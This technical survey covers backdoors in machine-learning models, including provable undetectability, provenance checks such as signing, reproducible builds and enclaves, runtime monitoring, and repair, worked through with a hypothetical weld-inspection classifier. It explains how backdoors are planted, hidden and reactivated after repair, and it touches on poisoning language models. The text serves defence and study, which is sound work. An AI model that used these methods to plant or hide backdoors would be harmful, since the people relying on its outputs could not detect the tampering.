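Some backdoors are provably undetectable under certain conditions, so even better scanners won't catch every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues gave the first such proofs in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One of their backdoors uses digital signatures, in which a secret key creates a signature and a public key checks it. The backdoored model treats part of its input as a message and another part as the signature. If the signature is valid, the model outputs the attacker's chosen answer.

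This is the most extreme form of the hard gate. A tester who can only query the model cannot find an input that activates the backdoor without forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Even a tester who could read the checking rule would not learn how to produce a valid signature. But someone reading the file could notice that an image classifier contains a signature check, so the proof does not rule out finding this backdoor by inspecting the graph.

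Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from a tester who has the architecture, all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training method and changes only the random numbers it uses. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain problems, such as finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many random measurements. The researchers conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", but their proof for a tester with full access covers only particular networks with one hidden layer.

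Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks and made it stronger. Their first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of random numbers, which training leaves unchanged, and produces a much shorter list. The attacker generates the matrix together with a secret list of whole numbers $z$ for which $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

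$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so the network gives almost the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, even though the two inputs differ. An honestly generated matrix also has such lists, but finding one is a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The attacker's only advantage is knowing one.

This proof protects the attacker however much computing power the tester has, while earlier proofs covered only testers with limited computing power. It holds because the backdoored and honest networks follow nearly the same probability distribution. The difference between the distributions is roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$, where the first layer turns $n$ numbers into $m$. If it turns 10,000 numbers into 100, the difference is 0.1, ignoring smaller factors in the formula, so no test could flag backdoored networks more than about 10 percentage points more often than honest ones.

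The theorem covers a narrower threat than its title might suggest. The secret gives the attacker a second, altered input that the network treats like the original, which could help someone get past a recognition system. It doesn't let the attacker force a chosen label onto any image, as with a yellow sticker. The theorem also requires that inputs be whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values, and that the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Ordinary ReLU layers don't meet the latter condition, and most image classifiers in use also train their first layer. However, Khilar cites work by Choudhary and colleagues that extends a weaker form of undetectability, against testers with limited computing power, to standard pretrained image classifiers.

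All these attackers construct the weights or choose the randomness themselves. An attacker who can only poison the data may have less freedom. According to Khilar, Kaneko argues in a paper that if training can teach a network to recognise a trigger, someone with access to the weights can reconstruct the recognition rule. A rule as hard to learn as a signature check could not enter the network through poisoned data. If this is correct, malicious suppliers can plant the strongest undetectable backdoors, but outsiders who poison a dataset cannot.

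The theorems also don't rule out defences that work without examining the finished weights. Bogdanov and colleagues' attack differs from honest training only in how the trainer generates the first layer. If trainers had to take that layer's weights from a public random source, and prove it, they could not build in a secret. A record of where the weights came from can therefore expose tampering that no scan could detect.

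It is sometimes possible to neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved this in 2025 for tasks whose correct answers follow certain simple mathematical rules. Suppose that the correct answer $g(x)$ is a linear function with no constant term. Then for any $r$,

$$g(x) = g(x+r) - g(r)$$

A user who receives a suspicious input $x$ can choose $r$ at random, run the model on $x+r$ and $r$, and subtract the second output from the first. Neither input is likely to contain the attacker's trigger, so the result is correct as long as the model is accurate on random inputs. The user doesn't need to know whether there is a backdoor, or whether it lies in the weights or the graph. The subtraction relies on the target function being linear. Recognising a stop sign is not a linear function, so the proof doesn't extend to image classifiers or language models.

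## Checks that follow a model through its whole life

A graph comparison or a weight scan examines a single version of a model. To act on the result, a defender also needs to know which code and data went into that version, and whether it is the version now in use. Childress and colleagues observe that developers rarely recheck an exported model against the one they validated.

Teams that inspect separately also miss weak evidence. Suppose one team reviews graphs, another checks training data, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. Among 1,000 clean models, each team gets about 50 false alarms and may learn to dismiss small oddities. If the false alarms are independent, both teams flag only about two or three of these models. An unexplained operation in a model's graph and a strange batch of labels in its training data are therefore much stronger evidence together than either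 is alone, but the teams will notice the coincidence only if they share their records.

### An invented weld inspector

A hypothetical company trains a classifier to label photographs of welds "sound" or "faulty". Its developers copy the model code from a public project, which also supplies 10,000 of their 40,000 training photographs. They try out the photographs in March, then download the code and photographs again in May for the full training run.

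In April, an attacker takes over the project maintainer's account and makes two changes. One adds an image test to the model code, so that a checkerboard sticker forces the label "sound". The other adds a green chalk mark to 200 photographs of faulty welds and relabels them "sound". The poisoned photographs contain no checkerboard, so the code that forces the label stays inactive during training and doesn't stop the network from learning the chalk mark. Either trigger works without the other, which makes this a redundant hybrid.

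### What to record at each stage

At each stage, the company can record the inputs, outputs and tools used, and then compare the result with something it already trusts.

| Stage | Record | Comparison | What it could reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Model code, its source and the reference graph | An independent copy of the same design | An architectural part in copied code | A backdoor in the original design |
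| Data | Source, label and hash of every file | An earlier copy of the dataset | A learned part, if someone altered the files | Poison that was there from the start |
| Training | Code, settings, random seeds, final weights and graph | Approved code and data, reference graph | Either part, if someone tampered with the run | Correct training on poisoned data |
| Fine-tuning | Starting weights, new data, new weights and graph | Last approved version | A swapped starting model or a new branch | A dormant learned part that fine-tuning activates |
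| Export and quantisation | Tool version, settings and output file | Independent rebuild, reference graph | A branch or weights that the tool changed | Either part, if already in the model |
| Compilation | Compiler version, processor and compiled program | Second compiler, outputs before compilation | A branch that affects the test outputs | A branch whose trigger is not in the tests |
| Deployment | Hash of the loaded file, hardware report, inputs and outputs | Released file, laboratory outputs | A replaced file, or either part when someone uses it | Triggers that nobody has used yet |

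A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number that works as a fingerprint. To link the stages, the company can include the previous stage's hash in each new one:

$$h_i = H(r_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $r_i$ is the record for stage $i$, $H$ is the hash function, and $\|$ joins two pieces of data. If someone later edits the data record, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every stage after it. An insider who controls all the records could recalculate the whole chain, so the company should also send each new hash to a log that its own staff can't edit.

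The graph needs its own hash because fine-tuning always changes the hash of the whole ONNX file. A hash of only the operations and their connections should stay the same after fine-tuning, so a change would show that something other than the weights is different.

### Hashes and signatures

Changing a single bit of a file completely changes its hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash under the standard functions. A digital signature also identifies the signer, who signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

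A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file and puts one signature on the whole list. The list can cover weights, configuration files and datasets. A recipient recalculates the hashes and rejects the model if any of them differs. *Sentry* (2025) also signs both models and datasets.

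The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) also recommends signing the model again after every transformation, such as fine-tuning or quantisation, and checking the signature immediately before the model loads into memory. At the first of the paper's three levels of maturity, an organisation signs finished models. At the second, it links each signature to those of the models and data it built on, and at the third, it signs detailed claims about the process in a form that software can check automatically.

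Large publishers have begun to adopt model signing. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, has also built signing into Google's Kaggle platform. But the abstract of an October 2026 conference talk (OpenSSF, 2026) still lists unsigned models among the gaps in AI provenance, along with fragmented histories, training environments that nobody can verify, and pipeline records that someone could alter unnoticed.

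Signing seems to add little work for a publisher. CoSAI's paper describes the change to NVIDIA's publishing process as seamless, although an NVIDIA employee was one of its editors. Checking can take longer when many organisations have contributed to a model. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that checking each contributor's claim in turn takes time proportional to the number of contributors, and that some models have dozens.

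A signature identifies the signer but doesn't show that the model is safe. CoSAI accepts this limit and leaves users to decide which signers to trust, and to stop trusting anyone who makes a false claim. A stolen account is harder to deal with. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that the signing service Sigstore ties short-lived keys to existing accounts. The attacker who took over the weld project's account could therefore produce valid signatures for the altered code and photographs. Sigstore also records signatures in a public log, so investigators could later see when the account signed the altered files.

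### Build records and inventories

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for recording how developers build software. For a model, exporting or compiling counts as a build. SLSA's *Build* track has three levels above zero:

- At level 1, a record exists, but anyone could forge it.
- At level 2, a hosted build service creates and signs the record, so a file that someone replaces afterwards no longer matches.
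- At level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing keys out of reach of the build steps.

Level 3 usually requires major changes to the build service. These would make it much harder for an insider to add a branch while an export is running, but level 3 doesn't certify the exporter, because SLSA rates a product separately from the software it depends on. A tampered exporter run on a level 3 service would still add its branch, and the company would receive a valid record naming that exporter. SLSA also doesn't cover suppliers who deliberately produce malicious software. Its developers give the example of SpySheriff, malware sold as protection against spyware.

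An inventory, often called a bill of materials, lists a product's components. If a component turns out to be unsafe, people can use the inventory to find which products contain it. *Agentic process evidence* notes that such lists don't record the process that made the product. An inventory is most useful after someone finds the first hybrid backdoor, when the weld company needs to know which of its other models use the same copied code.

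Inventories for public models are far from complete. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, automatically generated inventories for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. Completeness scores averaged 54 out of 100, and the highest was 68.7. Only 39% of the inventories named a dataset, 25% gave any training settings, and about one in 500 had a meaningful description. None contained information about the training process, though this may be partly due to the tool, which also failed to find a statement of intended use for any of the models. None of the fields the researchers counted describes the computational graph, so even a complete inventory of this kind could leave out the architectural part of a hybrid backdoor.

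### Rebuilding the exported file

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same inputs gets exactly the same file. An outsider can then check a published file without trusting its publisher. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, report that more than 96% of the packages Debian, a version of Linux, tests continuously are reproducible. They wanted to know whether the quantised language models that people download are too.

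The supplier of the original model may sign its full-precision weights, but users often run a smaller file that someone else has made from them. Liu and Tsai write the quantised file as

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

where $W$ is the original weights, $\theta$ the choice of precision for each part of the model, $C$ a calibration file, $M$ the other components, such as the tokenizer, and $E$ the software and hardware that did the work. A signature on $W$ doesn't tell a user which $Q$ to accept.

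The researchers examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF models, of which 198 had usable files. None recorded enough about the software and hardware to meet the researchers' standard for a rebuild. The weights and calibration data were available for up to 148, so the missing build records were the main obstacle.

Exact rebuilds are still possible for many of these files. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories, and the published descriptions alone were enough for only one. When they added the exact precision settings and controlled how the compiler rounded certain calculations, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on a standard PC processor, and five matched on an Apple one. The eighth came from an older version of the software, and they never found the settings that produced it.

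They also tested two independent toolchains, one on each kind of computer. With default settings, the two produced different files in three of four formats. A compiler can merge a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds the result once instead of twice, and this sometimes changes a stored weight. With merging turned off, all four formats matched. Turning it off had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model tested, but as of September 2026 merging was on by default.

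Exact matching has a great advantage over testing behaviour because it exposes a change even if the defender doesn't know the trigger. Approximate matching provides much less of that protection. In a model with 1.1 billion quantised weights, about two million small, randomly placed edits could pass as differences between computers. More carefully chosen edits made a model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of the three statistical tests detected them. Comparing the hashes of two files that should be identical would have exposed all of these edits.

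A rebuild checks only the step it repeats. If the original weights contain a backdoor, an untampered rebuild reproduces it exactly, as Liu and Tsai point out. The same is true of a branch in the original graph. Rebuilding the weld inspector's exported file would confirm that the exporter had worked correctly but leave both parts of the backdoor in place.

Compiled programs are harder to compare than quantised files, because two compilers normally produce different machine code from the same graph. The company can compare the intermediate graphs, if both compilers make them available, or compare the two programs' outputs on the same inputs. The second compiler must again come from an independent source. Childress and colleagues compare the threat to Ken Thompson's demonstration of a compiler that secretly adds a backdoor to the programs it compiles.

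### Attested hardware and verified training

Some processors can run software in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the computer's operator cannot read or alter. When the software starts, the hardware measures it and signs the result. A remote user checks this signed report, called an attestation, before trusting the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA's recent GPUs extend the protection from the main processor to the GPU, which does most of a model's calculations. The user verifies reports from both processors.

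*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 7% for running a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and almost none for one with 70 billion. It also warns that designers have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in return for speed, so the user still has to trust whoever guards the machines.

If the measurement includes the model file, attestation can show that a cloud server loaded the file the company released, but not that the file was safe. It also depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, so it doesn't protect against the malicious manufacturer in *HAMLOCK*.

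Enclaves can also help confirm that a stated training run produced a given set of weights. *EnclaveX* (2026) measures machine-learning programs while they run, including during training and fine-tuning. AICert, one of several systems that Erfan and colleagues list, ties the training settings and dataset hashes to the result in a hardware-backed record. Both are research systems, and *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* states that there is still no efficient way to bind evidence about training data to the models made from it.

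Most available enclaves are in CPUs, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes a compromise for training that protects personal data. The enclave holds the model and generates the random numbers, a fast but untrusted GPU computes the gradients, and the enclave checks a random sample of them by recomputing it. Keeping the random numbers in the enclave could also help against backdoors like those of Goldwasser and colleagues, which depend on manipulated randomness.

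A formula that Liu and Tsai use for checking parts of a file also shows how well such sampling works. If someone has altered $m$ of $N$ training steps and the verifier recomputes $k$ of them at random, the chance of catching at least one altered step is

$$P = 1 - \binom{N-m}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

Recomputing 300 steps of a 10,000-step run gives about a 95% chance of catching an attacker who altered 100 steps. If the attacker altered only one step, the chance is 3%. Sampling is therefore weak against a single large change, such as overwriting the weights once, unless the enclave also protects the weights.

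Even a complete check of the weld inspector's training would find nothing wrong, because the company ran the approved code correctly on the photographs it had listed. Training began with the branch already in the code and the poison already in the photographs.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) argues for enforcing such claims automatically, so that a pipeline blocks the release of any model without verifiable evidence of how its developers trained it. This would stop people from skipping checks under time pressure. The company would still have to decide what evidence to demand.

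### Comparing behaviour before and after each step

Comparing files works poorly when a step is supposed to change the model. The company can instead run one fixed set of test photographs before and after every step and compare the answers one by one. Overall accuracy can stay at 95% on 5,000 photographs even if the model has corrected 40 old mistakes and made 40 new ones.

Export and compilation should change a model's scores only by tiny rounding errors, quantisation changes them more, and fine-tuning may change many answers for good reasons. After export, it helps to compare the scores as well as the labels, because a leaky trigger detector added by the exporter might shift many scores slightly without changing any label.

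If none of $n$ randomly chosen test photographs gets a new label, the share of similar photographs that would get one is below $3/n$, with 95% confidence. For 5,000 test photographs, that limit is 0.06%. The estimate applies only to photographs like those in the test, so it gives no information about triggers.

The test set should therefore include possible triggers, such as patterns from published attacks and any fragments a scanner has recovered. The company should run these through each new form of the model, because fine-tuning, quantisation or compilation can activate a dormant backdoor. Comparing the model's outputs before and after a step won't reveal a trigger that works in both versions, so the tester also has to check each answer against the correct one.

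The final test should use the complete system. The weld inspector should be tested on real welds, some with stickers or marks, photographed and processed with the factory's own camera, software and processor. If the same saved photograph gets a different answer in the factory than in the laboratory, something between the two has changed the answer. *HAMLOCK* argues that a customer often can't examine the weights inside a finished custom chip, because the chip may load them only at run time or store them in encrypted form. Testing inputs and outputs may then be the only option.

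Such a test can also miss a backdoor because it is run too early. *HAMLOCK* describes circuits that could wait for a sequence of events or for months of operation before responding to a trigger. A backdoor in the graph alone could not easily do this in an ordinary image classifier, which has no memory of earlier images.

### Monitoring the model in use

A runtime monitor checks a deployed model for signs that someone is using a trigger. Unlike earlier tests, it has a chance to detect the attacker's actual trigger, because the attacker must eventually present it to the model.

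Childress and colleagues describe SentiNet, which draws a heat map of how much each part of an image influenced the model's answer and could pick out a sticker that outweighs everything else in the picture. They suggest that a malicious branch would produce the same kind of concentrated pattern. This may not hold for a branch that bypasses the convolutional layers, because SentiNet's heat maps use gradients from those layers. A faint trigger spread over the whole image would also leave no single region to highlight.

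Other monitors check only outputs, and they can flag so many clean inputs that their alarms are useless. In one *HAMLOCK* test on ImageNet with the malicious circuit active, the monitor BBCaL flagged 69% of triggered images and 70% of clean ones.

Once a reviewer has found an unexplained branch, a developer can record its output for every image. If the output stays at zero for a million images and then jumps, the image that caused the jump probably contains the trigger. This check is useful for investigating a suspect model in a safe setting, but a company with a clean alternative shouldn't keep the suspect model in service. A learned backdoor usually has no single value that a developer can monitor in this way.

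Saving the inputs is useful even if no alarm sounds, because if the company later learns about a trigger, it can search its saved photographs to see whether anyone has used it. Storage costs money, and privacy rules may limit how long a company can keep inputs that contain personal data.

### What official guidance covers

Official guidance recommends several of these measures but contains little about architecture. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have appropriate protection against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and model flaws. A hidden branch in a downloaded model could count as tampering with a pretrained component. The weld company copied only code, so its branch fits better under model flaws, which the article does not define.

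ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI in 2025. Developers must keep an audit trail and publish hashes of the model components they release, and operators must log and monitor the system's behaviour. NIST's 2024 guidance on secure development of generative AI recommends that developers track where training data came from and verify outside models before using them. A company could extend each of these measures to the model's computational graph, but none specifically includes comparing an exported graph with a trusted reference, so a company could follow them all carefully and still miss the architectural part of a hybrid backdoor.

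### Downloaded models with few records

Few users of a downloaded model can get records of its data and training, and most couldn't afford to repeat the training. CoSAI acknowledges that organisations with detailed records will have to work with suppliers that offer only basic signatures, and accept a partial check.

Some simple steps still remove part of the risk. If the model uses a well-known design, a user can load only the weights into a trusted copy of the code, which leaves out any branch the supplier added. If the original weights are available, the user can quantise and export them instead of downloading a stranger's converted file. The user can also save the hashes, the graph and a set of test outputs on the day of the download, then check later updates against them.

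None of these steps reveals the learned part of a backdoor if it was in the weights from the beginning. To guard against that, the user has to rely on scans or choose a supplier with better records. A small team would probably do best to start with file hashes, a reference graph and a fixed test set, which need little computing power, and save attestation and training checks for high-risk models or work done on other people's machines.

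### Widening the search after one alarm

The weld company made its reference graph from the code it copied in May, so the reference contains the hidden branch and every later graph matches it.

| Check | Checkerboard branch | Chalk-mark backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures on the May download | Missed | Missed |
| Photographs compared with the March copy | Missed | Found 200 altered files |
| Exported graph compared with the company's reference | Missed | Missed |
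| Independent rebuild of the exported file | Missed | Missed |
| Ordinary test photographs before and after each step | Missed | Missed |
| Copied code compared with the project's March release | Found | Missed |

Only the comparison of the photographs raises an alarm during the company's routine checks. If the data team handles the alarm alone, it will restore the 200 original photographs and ask for the model to be retrained. The chalk mark will then stop working and the test results will look normal, but the checkerboard will still force the label "sound".

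A shared record shows that the altered photographs and the model code came from the same account and that both changed after March. This gives an investigator a reason to compare the code with the March release, which the company didn't have before, and the comparison will reveal the image test. An official version of the same design from another source would also work as a reference. The investigator should expect some harmless differences but ask for an explanation of every difference. A design produced by an automated search may have no clean original to compare with.

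The investigation should then cover the remaining stages, including those with no connection to the stolen account. An attacker who planted two parts may have planted a third, perhaps in the exporter, the compiler or the deployed file. Likewise, if the first alarm comes from the graph, the company should screen the training photographs and scan the weights, even if the branch seems to explain everything.

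Meanwhile, the company should stop using the model, keep copies of the suspicious files, and use its inventory to find other models that contain the copied code. It can also search the factory's saved photographs for chalk marks and checkerboards. A person should reinspect any weld labeled "sound" in a photograph that shows either one.

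## Removing both parts and testing that they are gone

The weld company now knows about the checkerboard branch and the chalk-marked photographs, and it has to decide how much of the old model it can keep. It needs remedies that together address both parts of the backdoor.

### What each remedy can reach

| Remedy | Effect on the learned part | Effect on the architectural part |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean data | Often weakens it | None |
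| Fine-pruning | Often weakens it | None |
| Adversarial unlearning | Often weakens it | None |
| Distillation into a new network | Usually removes it | Removes it if the new network has a trusted architecture |
| Retraining from scratch | Removes it if the data are clean | None |
| Cutting out a branch | None, though it disables a split hybrid | Removes that branch |
| Rebuilding from a trusted architecture | None if the developer keeps the old weights | Removes it |
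| Protective trainable layers | May distort the trigger | May distort the trigger |

*Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (Dunnett, Arablouei et al., 2025) reports that fine-tuning methods have generally outperformed pruning, but lose more of their effect than pruning does when the defender has few clean examples. Fine-tuning methods also often fail to restore the correct label. For example, a repaired traffic-sign classifier might stop labelling a stickered stop sign "speed limit" but label it "warning" instead.

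Fine-pruning switches off the parts of a network that are inactive on clean images, on the assumption that only the trigger activates them, and then fine-tunes the rest. Newer methods learn what to remove. Dunnett and colleagues temporarily remove the parts that the ordinary task needs, search for image changes that still make the remaining network misclassify, and then prune the network to cancel the effect of those changes. Pruning acts on the outputs of trained layers, so it doesn't change a branch made of fixed operations. Bober-Irizar and colleagues state that their backdoor survives fine-pruning, although they report no figures.

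Adversarial unlearning alternates between attacking the model and repairing it:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\big]$$

The inner step looks for a small change $\delta$ that causes as many errors as possible on clean images. The outer step adjusts the weights $\theta$ until the model gives the correct labels $y$ despite this change. In a model with a learned backdoor, the search should find something close to the trigger, but a branch that responds only to an exact pattern gives it no gradient to follow.

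Distillation is the only remedy in the table that can remove both parts in one step, because the student network can have a trusted architecture. Backdoors with natural triggers can still transfer to the student. Despite its name, Neural Attention Distillation keeps the old network and trains it to match the internal attention maps of a cleaner teacher, so any branch planted in the architecture remains.

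Cutting out a branch deletes only the operations a reviewer has found, while rebuilding replaces the whole graph, including anything the reviewer missed. If the branch outputs exactly zero on ordinary images, deleting it doesn't change the model's answers on them. If it outputs a small signal, the surrounding weights have adapted to that signal, and accuracy may drop until the developer fine-tunes the model.

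### A removal result that the cited paper doesn't contain

Childress and colleagues report that Bober-Irizar and colleagues removed the checkerboard branch, which lowered attack success from 100% to 2% without reducing clean accuracy. That experiment does not appear in Bober-Irizar and colleagues' published paper, its appendices or the 2022 preprint.

The 2% figure also doesn't fit the paper's main measure, which counted any wrong label as a success for the attacker. Even an AlexNet that was never attacked mislabelled 22.2% of images with the checkerboard, and removing the branch is unlikely to make an attacked network do better than that. A rate of 2% would be more plausible for the targeted version of the attack, where only one wrong label counts, but the paper reports no removal test for that version either.

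Cutting out a complete, separate branch should still work, because nothing then connects the detector to the answer. If attack success stays at around 40% after the cut, the remaining success in a hybrid could come from the weights. The survey by Childress and colleagues instead attributes it to other hidden branches and advises the defender to keep removing them, but if the graph is already clean, cutting more operations would only damage the model.

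### Protective layers around a suspect model

Langford and colleagues tested a way to disable a backdoor without finding it. They added two trainable layers to the suspect model. The first sits before the model and recombines the colour values of each pixel, and the second sits after the model and recombines the class scores. The user trains these layers, so the attacker can't predict what an image will look like when it reaches the trigger detector.

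Suppose the front layer turns each pixel value $v$ into $0.8v + 0.1$. White falls from 1 to 0.9, and black rises from −1 to −0.7. A detector that requires exactly 1 and −1 no longer fires. The checkerboard detector also responds to weaker contrasts, but its response is very steep. With the constants that Bober-Irizar and colleagues give for their earlier white-block detector, its signal would fall about a thousandfold. If training stretched the range of pixel values instead, the signal would grow.

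Langford and colleagues write that the layers effectively disrupted their backdoors, but they report no attack success rates for the test. In one passage they say accuracy was preserved, but in another they mention a minor loss and call the backdoor partially disabled. They also acknowledge that the malicious behaviour remains in the model, although the attacker no longer knows how to trigger it. An attacker who obtained the front layer's weights could probably work out how to do so.

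The layers may be less effective against the learned part of a hybrid. Learned backdoors often respond to approximate versions of their triggers, and a front layer that keeps ordinary images recognisable may keep a yellow sticker recognisable too.

### How well repairs to the weights work

Yu (2026), in *InstantForget*, compared several remedies on the same backdoored ResNet-18 classifiers. The classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, using four kinds of trigger. Before repair, each backdoor succeeded on at least 98% of triggered images. The table gives attack success after repair.

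| Remedy | Patch | Faint overlay | Slight warping | Wave pattern | Average | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 20.7% | 41.1% | 62.1% | 9.9% | 33.4% | 94.2% |
| I-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 25.9% | 58.1% | 82.4% | 63.3% | 57.4% | 92.5% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 10.4% | 17.1% | 94.7% | 9.9% | 33.0% | 94.1% |
| NPD, another repair method | 62.9% | 12.7% | 46.5% | 24.1% | 36.6% | 93.1% |
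| InstantForget | 0.7% | 0.0% | 27.7% | 0.0% | 7.1% | 89.2% |
| Retraining on clean data | 0.7% | 0.1% | 7.0% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 95.3% |

Only retraining dealt with all four triggers, and it also gave the best clean accuracy. The other repairs may be slightly more effective than reported. Three of their attack success rates are close to 10%, the share of CIFAR-10 images that belong to the attacker's class. If the software counted those images as successful attacks, the true rates would be lower. Yu's definition excludes them, so this is only a guess.

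InstantForget leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is running. It looks at the list of features $h$ that the network passes to its final layer, and measures how unusual they are:

$$s(h) = (h-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average for clean images, and $\Sigma$ describes how clean images vary around it. If the score exceeds a threshold, the method replaces the features with the average for clean images outside the attacker's class. Yu set the threshold so that about 10% of clean images would also exceed it, which explains the lower clean accuracy. Accuracy on the attacker's class fell further, from 96.9% to 84.7%.

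Yu tested the method with the same settings on eight types of network. Average attack success was below 11% on six of them, but 89.1% on VGG16-BN and 72.0% on EfficientNet-B0. The method flagged only 10% and 27% of triggered images in those two networks, because triggered images produced features too similar to clean ones. When Yu trained backdoors to resist the method, it flagged 97% of triggered images, but replacing their features no longer changed the answer, and attack success was 99.6%.

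InstantForget needs no triggered images in use, but Yu used some to choose its settings. It also requires knowing which class the attacker is targeting. Yu tested it only on learned backdoors. It might flag a branch that distorts the features before the final layer, but it would miss one that changes the class scores after that layer.

### An order of repair

For a suspected hybrid, the steps depend on each other, so their order matters.

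1. Isolate the model. The company takes it out of service and keeps an untouched copy, because later tests need the original graph and weights.
2. Replace the graph with a trusted one. This removes every added branch, including any that reviewers have missed.
3. Clean or replace the data. New weights will learn whatever poison remains.
4. Retrain from new random weights. Starting from the old weights could preserve traces of the learned part.
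5. Export and compile with trusted tools. A tampered tool could add a branch to a model that is otherwise clean.
6. Retest the model in the form that will run, since quantisation or compilation can activate a dormant backdoor.

The defender removes the branch from the graph before retraining because it can interfere with corrective training. A branch like Langford and colleagues' blocks the gradient from triggered examples, so retraining on them leaves the learned part unchanged. If the branch instead adds a large number to the score for "speed limit", training on correctly labelled stop signs with stickers may adjust the weights to counteract the branch rather than remove the learned response to the sticker. Once the branch is gone, that adjustment has nothing to offset and could itself cause wrong answers.

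Filtering the data may not be enough, because the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. Suppose an attacker plants 5,000 poisoned documents in a language model's training text and a filter removes 95% of them. The remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their simple backdoor. If the company can do without a doubtful source, dropping it is safer than filtering it.

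The weld inspector example shows what happens if the company skips a step. Suppose the attacker has also tampered with the exporter so that it adds the checkerboard test to every file it writes.

| What the company reuses | Checkerboard sticker | Chalk mark |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No effect | No effect |
| The copied model code | Forces "sound" | No effect |
| The altered photographs | No effect | Forces "sound" |
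| The tampered exporter | Forces "sound" after export | No effect |

The exporter is the easiest to overlook, because the company could replace the graph, restore the photographs, retrain the model and test both triggers in the laboratory without seeing anything wrong. The checkerboard trigger would work again only in the exported file, and it would return in every later release until somebody replaced the exporter.

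### When retraining costs too much

Few users could repeat the original training of a large language model. If the poison entered during fine-tuning, though, the developer can discard the fine-tuned weights and repeat only the fine-tuning from a trusted starting model. Switching to another supplier's model may cost less than repairing a suspect one.

A user who has to keep the suspect weights should first load them into a trusted graph. After that, only a learned part that works without the architectural part can still do harm, and removing it requires repairing the weights. In Yu's comparison, the standard repairs left average attack success between 33% and 57%, and the best repair depended on the trigger, which a defender may not know.

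The user could also distill the model into a smaller network if they have the resources to train one. The training inputs should come from a source the supplier doesn't control.

The harm from any remaining backdoor depends on what the model can do and who can send it inputs. The weld company could use the model only to decide which welds an inspector looks at first, and have a person check every weld before approval. An operator could let a language model with a suspected backdoor summarise documents but not run commands or send files. Protective layers or a method like InstantForget can reduce the risk further, but a model that needs them is a poor choice for decisions that nobody checks.

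### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate shows that the original trigger no longer works. It doesn't show that the weights have lost what they learned. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, measured how much of a backdoor survives a repair. They pick out the neurons that the trigger affects most and compare their activations on triggered images in a backdoored, a repaired and a clean model. For one layer, the measure is

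$$\frac{S_{\text{repaired}} - S_{\text{clean}}}{1 - S_{\text{clean}}}$$

where each $S$ is that model's similarity to the backdoored one. If the repaired model has a similarity of 0.8 and the clean one 0.3, the result is about 0.71. A value of 0 means that the repaired model behaves internally like a clean one, and a value of 1 means that it behaves like the backdoored one. The full measure averages this over all layers.

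The measure stayed high in repaired models whose attack success had fallen almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues then reactivated the backdoors by making small changes to the original triggers. They tested nine attacks and eight defences, on image classifiers and on a model that matches images with text. The attacker doesn't have to alter the repaired model or even see its weights. A malicious supplier, for example, could try public repair methods on its own copy of the model to find an altered trigger that still works after repair.

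Small, carefully chosen changes to an input can fool clean models too. The EVAS trigger generator, for example, fooled an ordinary ResNet-18. A successful attack on a repaired model is therefore evidence of a surviving backdoor only if the same attack is much less successful on a clean model.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) compared how repaired models and clean models responded to training on poisoned data. Models repaired with each of the tested methods quickly relearned the backdoor, while clean models did not learn it in the same way. This difference held across datasets, architectures and amounts of poisoned data.

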